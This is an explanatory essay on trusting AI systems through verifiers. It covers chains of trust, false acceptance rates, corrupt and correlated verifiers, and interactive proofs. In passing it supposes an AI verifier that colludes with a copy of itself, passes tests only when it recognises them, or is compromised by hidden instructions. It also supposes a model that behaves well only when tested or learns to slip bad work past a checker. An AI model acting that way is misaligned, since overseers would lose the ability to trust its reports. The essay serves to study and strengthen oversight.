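# Trusting an AI System Because Another System Has Checked It

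## What it means to trust a system through its verifier

Transitive trust is trust in one thing that rests on trust in another. A lender who has never seen a company's books accepts its accounts because the lender trusts the auditor who signed them. The same arrangement is now common with artificial intelligence (AI). Someone who cannot examine an AI model, or cannot follow what it has produced, relies on it because a program, an auditing firm or a second AI model has checked it. Whether that makes sense depends on what the person knows about the checker.

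The **overseer** is the person or body that has to decide whether to rely on something. The **system** is what they might rely on, usually an AI model or its output, but sometimes an ordinary program or an organisation. The **verifier** checks the system and reports to the overseer. Other fields have similar roles under other names. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a document from the body that develops internet standards. It describes a relying party, a verifier and an attester, which is a device that has to show it is in good order. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, describes users, a practitioner and a responsible party. Mathematical work on interactive proofs has only two parties, a powerful prover that may lie and a weak verifier that is assumed to be honest, but in practice an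 overseer cannot assume that the verifier is honest.

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. A verifier's report can lead someone to trust a system that isn't trustworthy. The verifier may itself need another verifier to vouch for it, which creates a **chain of trust**, a series of verifiers, each vouching for the next, that ends at the system.

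### Why the overseer cannot simply look

Some systems are too large for a person to check by reading. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives the proof's length as 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without sleep, would take more than six months.

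Speed makes this worse. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 an AI project at Anthropic generated 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Outside mathematics, AI output arrives continuously in small pieces. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes working arrangements in which one model consumes, checks or acts on another's output with limited human review.

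A system may also be more capable than the overseer in the respect that matters. A manager who knows no cryptography cannot tell whether an encryption program is secure, no matter how long they spend reading its code. Finally, the system may be secret. Users of a closed AI model have to trust the developer's account of its training, and they cannot tell whether a good test score comes from ability or from training on that test, as *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out.

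The verifier is often easier to examine than the system it checks. A proof checker can be a short program, and an auditing firm has a licence and a track record. An AI verifier may be as opaque as the system it checks, but the overseer can at least test it on cases where the answer is already known.

### Three kinds of vouching

A shopper who doubts the total on a receipt can add up the prices with a calculator. She has to believe that the calculator adds correctly and that the items listed are the ones in her bag, but not that the shop is honest. This is vouching by **recheckable evidence**. A formal proof, which a computer has checked down to the basic rules of logic, works the same way on a much larger scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within about a day of its release, and that several checkers written in different programming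 languages accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted one such run on the day of release. All 175,187 modules had compiled, and one independent checker had checked the whole exported proof in under 28 minutes. The people who ran these checks did not have to trust Alpöge or the AI that wrote the proof.

"Anyone can recheck it" needs some qualification. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own machine ran out of memory, and the attempt succeeded only after Anthropic, whose work was being checked, gave access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Most people will never run such a check and will take somebody's word that it passed. They still have fairly good reason to believe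 it, because any stranger with a large enough computer could expose a false report.

An immigration officer has no such recourse. The officer sees a passport but not the birth certificate behind it, and so has to believe that the issuing agency checked genuine papers competently and honestly, that nobody has forged the passport, and that nothing relevant has changed since. This is **attestation**, in which the verifier reports something that only it has seen. Birkholz and colleagues use the passport as the model for one way of passing on a verifier's result, in which the system carries the result and shows it to whoever asks. They contrast it with the background check, in which the overseer forwards the system's evidence to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model is more convenient, but the result can become out of date.

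Audit reports are also attestations, and they offer different levels of assurance. *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), a standard from the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, distinguishes two. A practitioner who gives "reasonable assurance" has reduced the risk of passing a materially false account to an acceptably low level, and states an opinion. For "limited assurance", the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggested a material misstatement. A reader who takes a clean limited assurance report to mean that nothing is wrong is relying on a claim the verifier didn't make.

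Suppose a reader who knows no Japanese asks one chatbot to translate a letter and a second chatbot whether the translation is faithful. The second chatbot's answer is a **judgement**. Unlike an attestation, it does not depend on privileged access, since the reader has the same two texts. But he cannot evaluate them, so he has to believe that the second chatbot knows Japanese well enough to catch a subtle mistake and that it reports what it finds. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that an AI system is safe, sets the same two conditions for deferring to AI advisors: they must be able to judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and they must consistently use that ability. According to the paper, the ability should be easy to confirm by watching the advisors at work. That seems optimistic unless people can check the advisors' answers themselves.

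Because accepting a judgement takes so much trust, designers try to rely on fewer of them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in use, distinguishes a "hard" verifier, which rests on cryptography, from a "soft" one, whose interpretation of events participants have to trust. It recommends relying on the hard verifier alone wherever possible, and letting people challenge and appeal the soft verifier's findings.

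Cryptography can even turn some attestations into evidence that others can recheck. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, so a developer can prove a fact about a model without showing the model to anyone. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes auditing AI software this way, but notes that the method relocates trust rather than eliminating it. Instead of relying on the developer's honesty, the auditor relies on the soundness of the cryptography and on whatever mechanism ties the proof to the model actually under audit. Attested training, in which hardware certifies the code and data that went into a model, similarly shifts trust from the developer to the hardware vendor, according to *Can Open Be Too Open?*. That may well be worthwhile, since a chip maker has less reason to lie about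 a model than the company selling it, but the overseer still has to know whom or what they are now trusting.

### What a verifier can promise

Every check compares the system with a **specification**, a precise statement of what the verifier checks for. The specification may differ from what people want. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample.

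A verifier is **sound** if it never accepts anything false or unsafe, or does so only with a small stated probability. It is **complete** if it accepts anything true or safe when given the right evidence. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound.

The **false acceptance rate** is the share of bad systems or outputs that a verifier passes. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the example of a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. A good setting might let a random stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000. A stricter setting would keep out more strangers but lock the owner out more often.

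To estimate the chance that a program which passed is bad, the overseer needs to know how often the verifier passes bad programs and have some idea of how common bad programs were to begin with. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 10% of bad programs and correctly passes every good one. If 10 programs in 100 are bad, one of the 91 that pass is bad. If 50 are bad, five of the 55 that pass are bad, or one in eleven.

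The other caution is that the rate is an average over some collection of bad cases, whereas mathematical soundness covers the worst case. A sound verifier accepts a false statement with no more than the stated probability, however cleverly a dishonest prover argues. The phone's one in 10,000 rate applies to random strangers, not to a thief with a mask of the owner's face. An AI system trained to win a verifier's approval may be more like the thief than like a random stranger.

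The **trusted computing base** is every component whose failure would void the verifier's guarantee. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean is built around one small trusted component, the kernel, which has to check every proof. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are outside the trusted computing base, because a mistake in them should lead the kernel to reject the proof. The kernel and the hardware it runs on are inside it. Lean's developers also recommend running a proof through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. When the verifier is an AI model, the trusted computing base cannot be this small, because it includes the whole model and the process that trained it.

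A **root of trust** is the first link in a chain of checks, and nothing else in the chain checks it. Birkholz and colleagues describe how, when a computer starts up, code in permanent memory measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the operating system. No part of the machine measures the permanent memory, so the overseer can rely only on the manufacturer's assurance about it. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, follows an international standard in defining the term as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. NIST's *roots of trust* concludes that such components must be secure by design.

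### Four ways a link can fail

A verifier can make mistakes. A checker may have a bug, an auditor may misread a ledger, or a model may miss a flaw in code. The overseer wants to know how often the verifier makes mistakes and on what kinds of cases. Tests with known answers can partly show this.

A verifier can also work perfectly and check the wrong property. The botched version of Fermat's theorem is harmless here because it is false, so a sound checker will reject any proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the reader supposes does more damage. Xena discusses a paper, released by OpenAI with Lean code, that claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper, not the headline result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code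 proved the headline result. A better checker would not fix this, because somebody still has to read the specification, which can itself be long. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the parts that define the sporadic groups.

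A verifier is compromised when an outsider gains control of it, whether by stealing its signing key, altering its program or, if it is an AI, hiding instructions in the material it reviews. Its past record is then no longer a guide to whether its reports are reliable. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an overseer who stores a verifier's key assumes nobody has compromised the verifier since. They suggest that a stricter overseer could require the verifier to submit evidence about itself before relying on its reports about anything else.

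A verifier can collude with the system it checks, without any outsider's involvement, by accepting work it has grounds to reject, to benefit the system or both of them. An auditor anxious to keep a client can do this, and so, in principle, can an AI model that is checking a copy of itself. Tests with known answers give weak protection, because a colluding verifier can check honestly whenever it recognises a test.

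All four failures look the same to the overseer, because in each one the verifier passed a bad system. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the verifier, and most of what people know about verifiers comes from three bodies of work.

In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a formal proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Engineers have built such checkers, measured them and looked for their bugs. Their experience is relevant to error and wrong specifications, but hardly at all to collusion, since a proof checker has nothing to gain from it.

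The better source on collusion and compromise is the history of certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities to web browsers, and of the paid auditors who inspect them. The evidence is documented cases involving real institutions, money and attackers, so it leaves out anything that went undetected.

Neither record covers verdicts that people cannot recheck. Researchers have proposed two methods for such cases. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In recursive oversight, AI models already judged trustworthy help oversee stronger ones, over several levels. The evidence for these methods consists of theorems that hold under stated assumptions and controlled experiments in which the researchers know the right answer but the judge does not.

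## Theory: how errors add up along a chain and across several verifiers

"Taller than" is a transitive relation because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, Ann is taller than Cal. If trust were transitive, an overseer who trusted a verifier would also trust everything the verifier trusted. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) urged computer security engineers not to assume that trust works this way. They worried that the verifier could then add to the things the overseer trusts without the overseer's consent, and sometimes without the overseer's knowledge. Under that assumption, someone who accepted an auditor's report would also be accepting every tool, contractor and AI model the auditor used.

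*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Bob recommends his garage to Alice because Carol, the mechanic, has always looked after his car superbly. Bob is honest, and his trust in Carol is justified. But Carol takes such good care of his car because she would like to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Bob only had evidence of how Carol treats him. Similarly, a tester who reports that an AI model behaved well during testing may only have evidence of how the model behaves when tested.

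Christianson also shows where a plausible proof of transitivity goes wrong. He splits trust into competence and honesty. Alice trusts Bob's competence on some matter if she would believe whatever she thought Bob believed about it. She trusts his honesty if she assumes that he believes what he says. Suppose that Alice trusts Bob on both counts, that Bob trusts Carol, and that Carol tells Alice something. Alice might reason that Bob would have believed Carol if he had heard her, and that since Bob is competent, she should believe Carol too. This argument doesn't depend on Bob's honesty. Alice's mistake is to assume that Carol's words would mean the same to Bob as they do to her. In the counterexample, Carol keeps the backup copy of Bob's secret key, and an emergency forces her either to publish it or to destroy it. She asks Alice to pass on a message stating what the key is. Bob knows that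 this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice takes it literally and forms a false belief, although Bob has said nothing to her.

Unlike trust, reliance passes down a chain. A software company that needs a security certificate relies on the certifier and on whoever ran the certifier's tests, even if it doesn't know the testers exist. But if the tests are public and the company has the skill to repeat them, it doesn't need to trust the certifier or the testers. So the problem mostly concerns attestations and judgements, not evidence that others can recheck.

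### Trusting a recommendation

Doing a job well and judging who else does it well are different abilities. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) calls trust in someone's ability to do the job "functional" trust, and trust in their ability to judge others "referral" trust. In a valid chain, the last link is functional and all the earlier ones are referral. An overseer may have good reason to trust an auditor's inspection of an AI model but no reason to trust the same auditor's opinion of other auditors.

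*Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) turned this distinction into a set of rules for trusting public keys, the numbers that let people check each other's digital signatures. A forger who passes off his own key as Bob's can sign documents in Bob's name, so Alice wants a certificate, a signed statement from someone else that the key is Bob's. Level 1 trust in a person is trust in the certificates they issue. Level 2 is trust in their recommendations of certificate issuers, level 3 is trust in their recommendations of recommenders, and so on. Each recommendation uses up a level, so if Alice trusts someone at level 3 and has their genuine key, she can accept their recommendation of another person at level 2.

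The rules also prevent circular reasoning. Suppose Alice trusts Yves to recommend certificate issuers, and a message signed with a key said to be Yves's recommends Xavier. Her only evidence that the key belongs to Yves is a certificate from Xavier. She can conclude nothing, because a dishonest Xavier could have invented the key, attributed it to Yves and used it to sign a recommendation of himself.

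Maurer then attaches probabilities. Alice is 90% sure that she has Xavier's genuine key and 70% sure that he is trustworthy, and Xavier's certificate for Bob's key carries a confidence of 80%. If these are independent, her confidence in Bob's key is $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.504$, or about even odds. Maurer writes that trust "is a resource that fades out very quickly" along a path of recommendations, and he advises using only a few levels.

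A second path can restore much of the loss. If Yves has also certified Bob's key, and the path through him is worth 0.612, the chance that at least one path holds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.504)(1 - 0.612) \approx 0.808.$$

Suppose instead that Xavier and Yves have both certified the key of a third person, Zoe, and only Zoe has certified Bob's. With a 70% chance that Zoe is trustworthy and 95% confidence in her certificate, Alice's confidence falls to 0.537. This is hardly more than she had with one path, because both paths run through Zoe. With the two separate paths, if Xavier also certifies Yves's key, her confidence rises only from 0.808 to 0.825. A third path through someone new raises it to 0.906.

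### Subjective logic and its discounting formula

A single probability cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, separates the two. An opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, and a base rate $a$, the probability one would assign without any evidence. Complete ignorance is $(b, d, u) = (0, 0, 1)$, while $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ represents an unlimited amount of evenly balanced evidence.

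Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, gives a formula for passing an opinion along a chain, which he calls discounting. Alice has an opinion $(b_B, d_B, u_B)$ of Bob as an adviser, and Bob has an opinion $(b_x, d_x, u_x)$ about some claim $x$. Alice's resulting opinion about $x$ is

$$b = b_B b_x, \qquad d = b_B d_x, \qquad u = d_B + u_B + b_B u_x.$$

In his example, Alice mostly distrusts Bob, at $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$, and Bob strongly believes the claim, at $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. Alice ends up at $(0.08, 0.01, 0.91)$. Her distrust of Bob leaves her uncertain about the claim, not convinced that it is false. Belief is multiplied at each step, so it shrinks along the chain, as it did for Maurer. A chain of seven opinions, each with a belief of 0.9, gives a final belief of 0.48.

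The formula is still in use. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) includes it, and *PaTAS* (2025) uses discounting in a method for assessing trust in neural networks. But it is one of several choices. Jøsang writes that there is no such thing as objective transitivity, and he offers two alternatives. One is for an adviser who consistently says the opposite of what he believes, so his denials count as support. The other takes into account the base rate of honesty, for example when a stranger asks the way to a good mechanic in a town known for its honest citizens. Jøsang warns that with this second version, someone who knows almost nothing about an adviser can become almost certain about the adviser's claim.

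Škorić and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that discounting does not keep track of evidence. In subjective logic $p$ observations for a claim and $n$ against it correspond to the opinion

$$(b, d, u) = \frac{(p,\ n,\ 2)}{p + n + 2}.$$

Suppose Alice has seen Bob's advice turn out well eight times and never badly, which gives $(0.8, 0, 0.2)$. Bob has 998 observations in favour of a claim and none against, which gives $(0.998, 0, 0.002)$. Discounting yields about $(0.798, 0, 0.202)$, and converting that back into evidence gives roughly eight observations. Nearly all of Bob's evidence is lost, and the amount left depends almost entirely on how much experience Alice has of Bob's advice.

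The formula can also count the same evidence twice. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday. Alice can discount each day's opinion and then combine the results, or combine the two days first and discount once. The two methods should agree, but with their numbers the first gives an uncertainty of 0.345 and the second 0.449. The first figure is too low because the method uses Alice's opinion of Bob twice, as if she had two separate grounds for trusting him. The usual remedy is to make each link appear only once in the calculation, but in some networks this is impossible without deleting links. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, by Jøsang and Bhuiyan, splits links instead.

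Škorić and colleagues propose a replacement that scales the evidence itself. If Alice gives Bob a weight of 0.8, his 998 observations become about 798, and the order of combination no longer matters. This seems reasonable if some of Bob's observations are bad and the rest are fine. It seems much less reasonable if Bob may be a fraud. If he is, all 998 observations are worthless, so no number of them should make Alice more confident in what he reports than she is in him. The old formula looks odd, but it is closer to the truth in that case.

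The right way to discount advice depends on what a bad adviser does. Muller and Schweitzer (2013) prove a version of this in *On Beta Models with Trust Chains*. They start with the standard estimate of someone's reliability: after $s$ good and $f$ bad interactions, and no other information, the probability that the next one will be good is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. They then let people ask third parties, who may lie. They show that every model that extends the standard one in this way has to assume something about how advisers lie or about how many interactions people have had, and that subjective logic does not satisfy the conditions for such an extension. *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* goes further and proves that, given some natural requirements on uncertainty, no non-trivial model can both combine evidence and chain recommendations while staying consistent with anybody's beliefs.

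An overseer can decide whether to trust one verifier without a general algebra of trust. They can write down how a bad verifier would behave, estimate how likely that is, and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence.

### Doubt about the verifier

Suppose 10% of the AI systems submitted to a verifier are unsafe, and the verifier passes 95% of safe systems and 0.1% of unsafe ones. Out of a million submissions, 900,000 are safe and 855,000 of those pass, while 100,000 are unsafe and 100 of those pass. The unsafe share therefore falls from 10% of submitted systems to 100 in 855,100 passed systems, or about 0.012%.

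This calculation takes the verifier's honesty for granted. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the verifier is corrupt and passes everything. An unsafe system can now pass either because an honest verifier made a mistake or because the verifier is corrupt, and the probability that a passed system is unsafe becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,(0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05)}{0.1\,(0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05) + 0.9\,(0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05)} \approx 0.0059.$$

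That is 0.59%, about fifty times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it, about 98%, comes from the possibility of corruption.

| What the overseer believes about the verifier | Share of passed systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| Certainly honest; passes 0.1% of unsafe systems | 0.012% |
| 5% chance of corruption; otherwise passes 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5% chance of corruption; otherwise passes none | 0.58% |
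| 2.5% chance of corruption; otherwise passes 0.1% | 0.30% |

When the measured false acceptance rate and the chance of corruption are both small, the overseer's actual false acceptance rate is roughly their sum. Here, halving the chance of corruption nearly halves the risk, while making the honest verifier perfect barely changes it. The two would contribute equally if the chance of corruption were about 0.1%, the same as the measured rate. Unless the overseer can argue that the chance of corruption is near 0.1%, a more accurate verifier helps little.

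The 0.59% is also an average of two very different situations. An overseer who submits 1,000 systems will probably accept no unsafe ones if the verifier is honest, but about 100 if it is corrupt. Using the same verifier more often does not even out this risk, because all the checks share it, just as 1,000 houses on one flood plain share the risk of a flood.

An overseer can use a verifier's record to judge whether it is corrupt. An honest verifier passes about 85.5% of what it receives, so it would pass 20 submissions in a row only about 4% of the time. After 20 straight passes, the overseer should raise the chance of corruption from 5% to about 55%. A single rejection should lower it to zero, but only because the corrupt verifier in this example never rejects anything. Deliberate collusion would presumably look more like a verifier that checks everyone honestly except one favoured developer.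 Such a verifier would reject plenty of systems, so the overseer can infer little from its rejections of other developers' systems about whether it would reject this one.

The 5% is harder to estimate because accuracy tests do not measure it. The overseer has to consider who built the verifier, who could alter it, what it or its owner would gain by passing bad systems, and how often similar verifiers have gone wrong. Any such estimate will be rough, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

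These doubts add up in a chain of trust. Suppose three verifiers stand between the overseer and the system, each vouching for the next, and a corrupt verifier anywhere makes the final report worthless. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt cannot exceed 15%, however the three are related. If they are independent, it is 14.3%, and the share of passed systems that are unsafe rises to about 1.6%. If one company runs all three and they can only become corrupt together, the chance is 5%. An overseer can therefore add the risks along a chain without underestimating the total. There is no equally safe shortcut for verifiers that work side by side, because shared weaknesses increase the risk in that arrangement.

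### When a second verifier helps

Adding a second verifier helps only if it catches faults that the first misses. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of faults, and an output is accepted only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, together they miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of faults, but if they always miss the same faults, they still miss 10%. Testing each verifier separately doesn't distinguish these cases, because each verifier misses 10% in both.

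Software engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer running them takes a majority vote. Separating the teams was supposed to make their errors independent. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when programs fail on the same inputs. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes it, is that some inputs are more difficult than others.

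Their argument carries over to verifiers directly, with faults in place of inputs. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a verifier built in a certain way misses fault $x$. This is a measure of the fault's difficulty. It will be near zero for an obvious fault and near one for a very subtle one. For a randomly chosen fault $X$, the probability that a single verifier misses it is the average difficulty, $E[\theta(X)]$. Now build two verifiers separately. For any particular fault their misses are independent, so both miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all faults gives

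$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \big(E[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\theta(X)\big).$$

The last step uses the definition of variance. The first term is the expected result if the misses were independent, and the second is the amount added because some faults are harder than others. Variance is never negative, so two verifiers built separately in the same way cannot be expected to do better than they would if their misses were independent, and they do equally well only if every fault is equally hard. This is true even if the teams never copied from each other or met, because when the first verifier misses a fault, that is evidence that the fault is difficult and so that the second will miss it too.

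Some numbers show how large the penalty can be. Suppose that 80% of faults are easy, and each verifier misses 2.5% of them, while the other 20% are hard, and each misses 40% of those. Each verifier still misses 10% overall. Both miss

$$0.8 \times 0.025^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 3.25\%$$

of faults, more than three times the 1% that independence would give. The second verifier misses nearly a third of the faults that got past the first. In the extreme case each verifier is certain to miss one fault in ten and certain to catch the rest. The variance is then 0.09, and both miss 10%.

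A majority vote can perform worse than a single verifier. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the journal version of their report, give a condition for several versions to be better than one. A condition is necessary because voting raises the chance of missing a fault that each verifier is more likely than not to miss. For example, if three verifiers each independently have a 60% chance of missing a certain fault, at least two of them will miss it about 65% of the time.

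Littlewood and Miller generalised the result in 1989 by allowing the two versions to come from different development methods. A fault that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so there are two difficulty functions, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)\big).$$

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. Suppose half of all faults are errors in logic and half are errors in timing. One verifier reads the code and misses 2% of the logic errors but 18% of the timing errors. The other runs the program and has the opposite pattern. Each misses 10% of faults overall, but both miss the same fault only 0.36% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. It therefore helps to choose a second verifier that tends to miss different faults, not just one built by different people.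 Two AI models trained on much the same text may well miss the same faults, and researchers have begun to measure how often such models' errors coincide.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification, a simplified decision about whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

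The experiment covered one fairly small problem and used student programmers, so the tenfold excess can't be used to predict how much the errors of two verifiers of another kind will overlap. But the experiment does refute the idea that separating the teams is enough. Hardware designers had also run into shared failures. One aircraft of the period crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

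Testing and repair can also make verifiers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If developers improve two verifiers using the same collection of known faults, the faults that remain will tend to be those outside the collection, which are the same for both.

The same reasoning applies to corruption. Suppose a second verifier just like the earlier one, with the same 5% chance of being corrupt, is added, and only systems that both pass are accepted. If the two are independent in every respect, the share of accepted systems that are unsafe falls from 0.59% to about 0.03%. If whoever corrupts one always corrupts the other, because the same company runs both, the share rises slightly, to about 0.61%. This is because, when the verifiers are honest, the second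 check rejects some safe systems as well as nearly all the unsafe ones, so a larger share of the accepted systems comes from the corrupt case. Maurer warned that two paths that share no certificate may still depend on each other if they run through people in the same organisation. He added that a complete description of such dependencies grows exponentially with the number of people involved, so in practice an overseer has to guess which ones matter.

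### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

A verifier's approval is weaker evidence when more of what it checks is bad, and on difficult tasks it can be much weaker. Suppose an AI system writes programs, and a verifier passes every good program and 2% of bad ones. If 5% of the AI's attempts at a fairly hard task are good, then out of 1,000 attempts, 50 good programs and 19 bad ones pass, so about 72% of the accepted programs are good. If only 0.5% of 1,000 attempts at a harder task are good, 5 good programs and about 20 bad ones pass, so only about 20% of the accepted programs are good.

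To get back to 72% on the harder task, the verifier's false acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, a tenth of what it was. A given verifier's approval is the weakest evidence of correctness on tasks where the AI rarely succeeds, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use AI for work that people find very difficult.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that bad work will be accepted. A system that cannot do a task but can submit 50 different bad attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past this verifier, if the verifier's mistakes are independent. An overseer who sees only the accepted attempt cannot tell it from a first-time success, so they need to know how many attempts came before it. If the system also learns from its rejections, the 2% error rate may be too low, because it was measured on ordinary bad work.

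On the harder task, a second verifier helps much less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. If it also passes 2% of bad programs, independently of the first, the share of good programs among those accepted rises from 20% to 93%. But the second verifier sees only programs that the first has passed, and the bad ones among them are likely to be unusually hard to detect. If it passes half of those, the share rises only to 33%. An overseer choosing a second verifier should therefore test the candidates on bad programs that the first one passed, since a candidate could score very well on bad programs in general and still pass many of these.

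## Theory: how a weak judge can check a stronger system

The calculations so far took a verifier's error rate as given. A verifier can sometimes keep that rate low by choosing its questions well, even when the system it is checking is far more capable and is trying to fool it. The basic method is an interactive proof, in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust.

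Suppose Priya is colour-blind and owns two balls that look identical to her. A friend tells her that one is red and the other green. To test this, she holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. She repeats this 20 times. The friend will always be right if the colours differ, but he can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If he gets every answer right, Priya has good reason to believe the colours differ, even though she can't see it. She doesn't need to trust him, as long as she keeps each coin toss secret until he has answered.

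Random questions can also catch lies about long calculations. Suppose a prover claims that a polynomial $g$ in 30 variables, with degree at most 3 in each, adds up to $C$ when summed over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. That sum has about a billion terms. Both sides do their arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. The prover starts by sending a polynomial in one variable, which should be the sum with the first variable left open:

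$$g_1(X) = \sum_{x_2,\dots,x_{30} \in \{0,1\}} g(X, x_2, \dots, x_{30}).$$

The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = C$, picks a random number $r_1$, and asks the prover to show that the sum with the first variable fixed at $r_1$ equals $g_1(r_1)$. This is the same kind of claim with 29 variables. After 30 rounds no variables remain, and the verifier only has to evaluate $g$ once. If the original claim was false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so unless the verifier picks one of those points, the next claim is also false. The chance that the verifier picks such a point in any of the 30 rounds is at most $90/p$, or about 4 in $10^{17}$ for $p$ near $2^{61}$.

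*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) constructs interactive proofs in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the verifier needs time nearly proportional to the length of the input. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

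These proofs work by turning each step of a computation into algebra, which is impossible if a step consists of asking a person whether an essay is persuasive. This is a serious limitation for AI. Theorists call such a step an oracle query, because the computation receives an answer but no record of how it was produced. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) cites a series of results showing that efficient verification is impossible for arbitrary computations with oracle queries, even if dishonest provers have limited computing power.

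The amount of computation required is another obstacle. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), producing a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it. For a neural network with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, proving a single pass took over a minute. A second prover can help with both problems.

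### Two provers and a referee

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers refereed delegation, in which a client sends the same computation to several servers and wants the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

Suppose two servers run a program of a billion steps and report different answers. The client, who cannot run the program, acts as the judge. Sending a server's full memory would take too long, so each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint of its memory at a given step. Nobody can feasibly find two different memory states with the same fingerprint.

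*VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes how the judge finds the error. The judge asks both servers for a fingerprint of their state at the halfway point, step 500 million. If the fingerprints match, the judge next asks about step 750 million, and if they differ, about step 250 million. Each round halves the range left to search. Since $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion, about 30 rounds narrow it to a single step, where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The judge carries out that step and sees which server is wrong. Thirty pairs of 32-byte fingerprints total less than two kilobytes.

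A dishonest server gains nothing by lying during the search. Its lies can change which step the search ends on, but the honest server's account of that step will still be correct. This works even if the client doesn't know which server is honest and the dishonest servers are all working together. If the disputed step is an oracle query, the judge can ask a person that one question.

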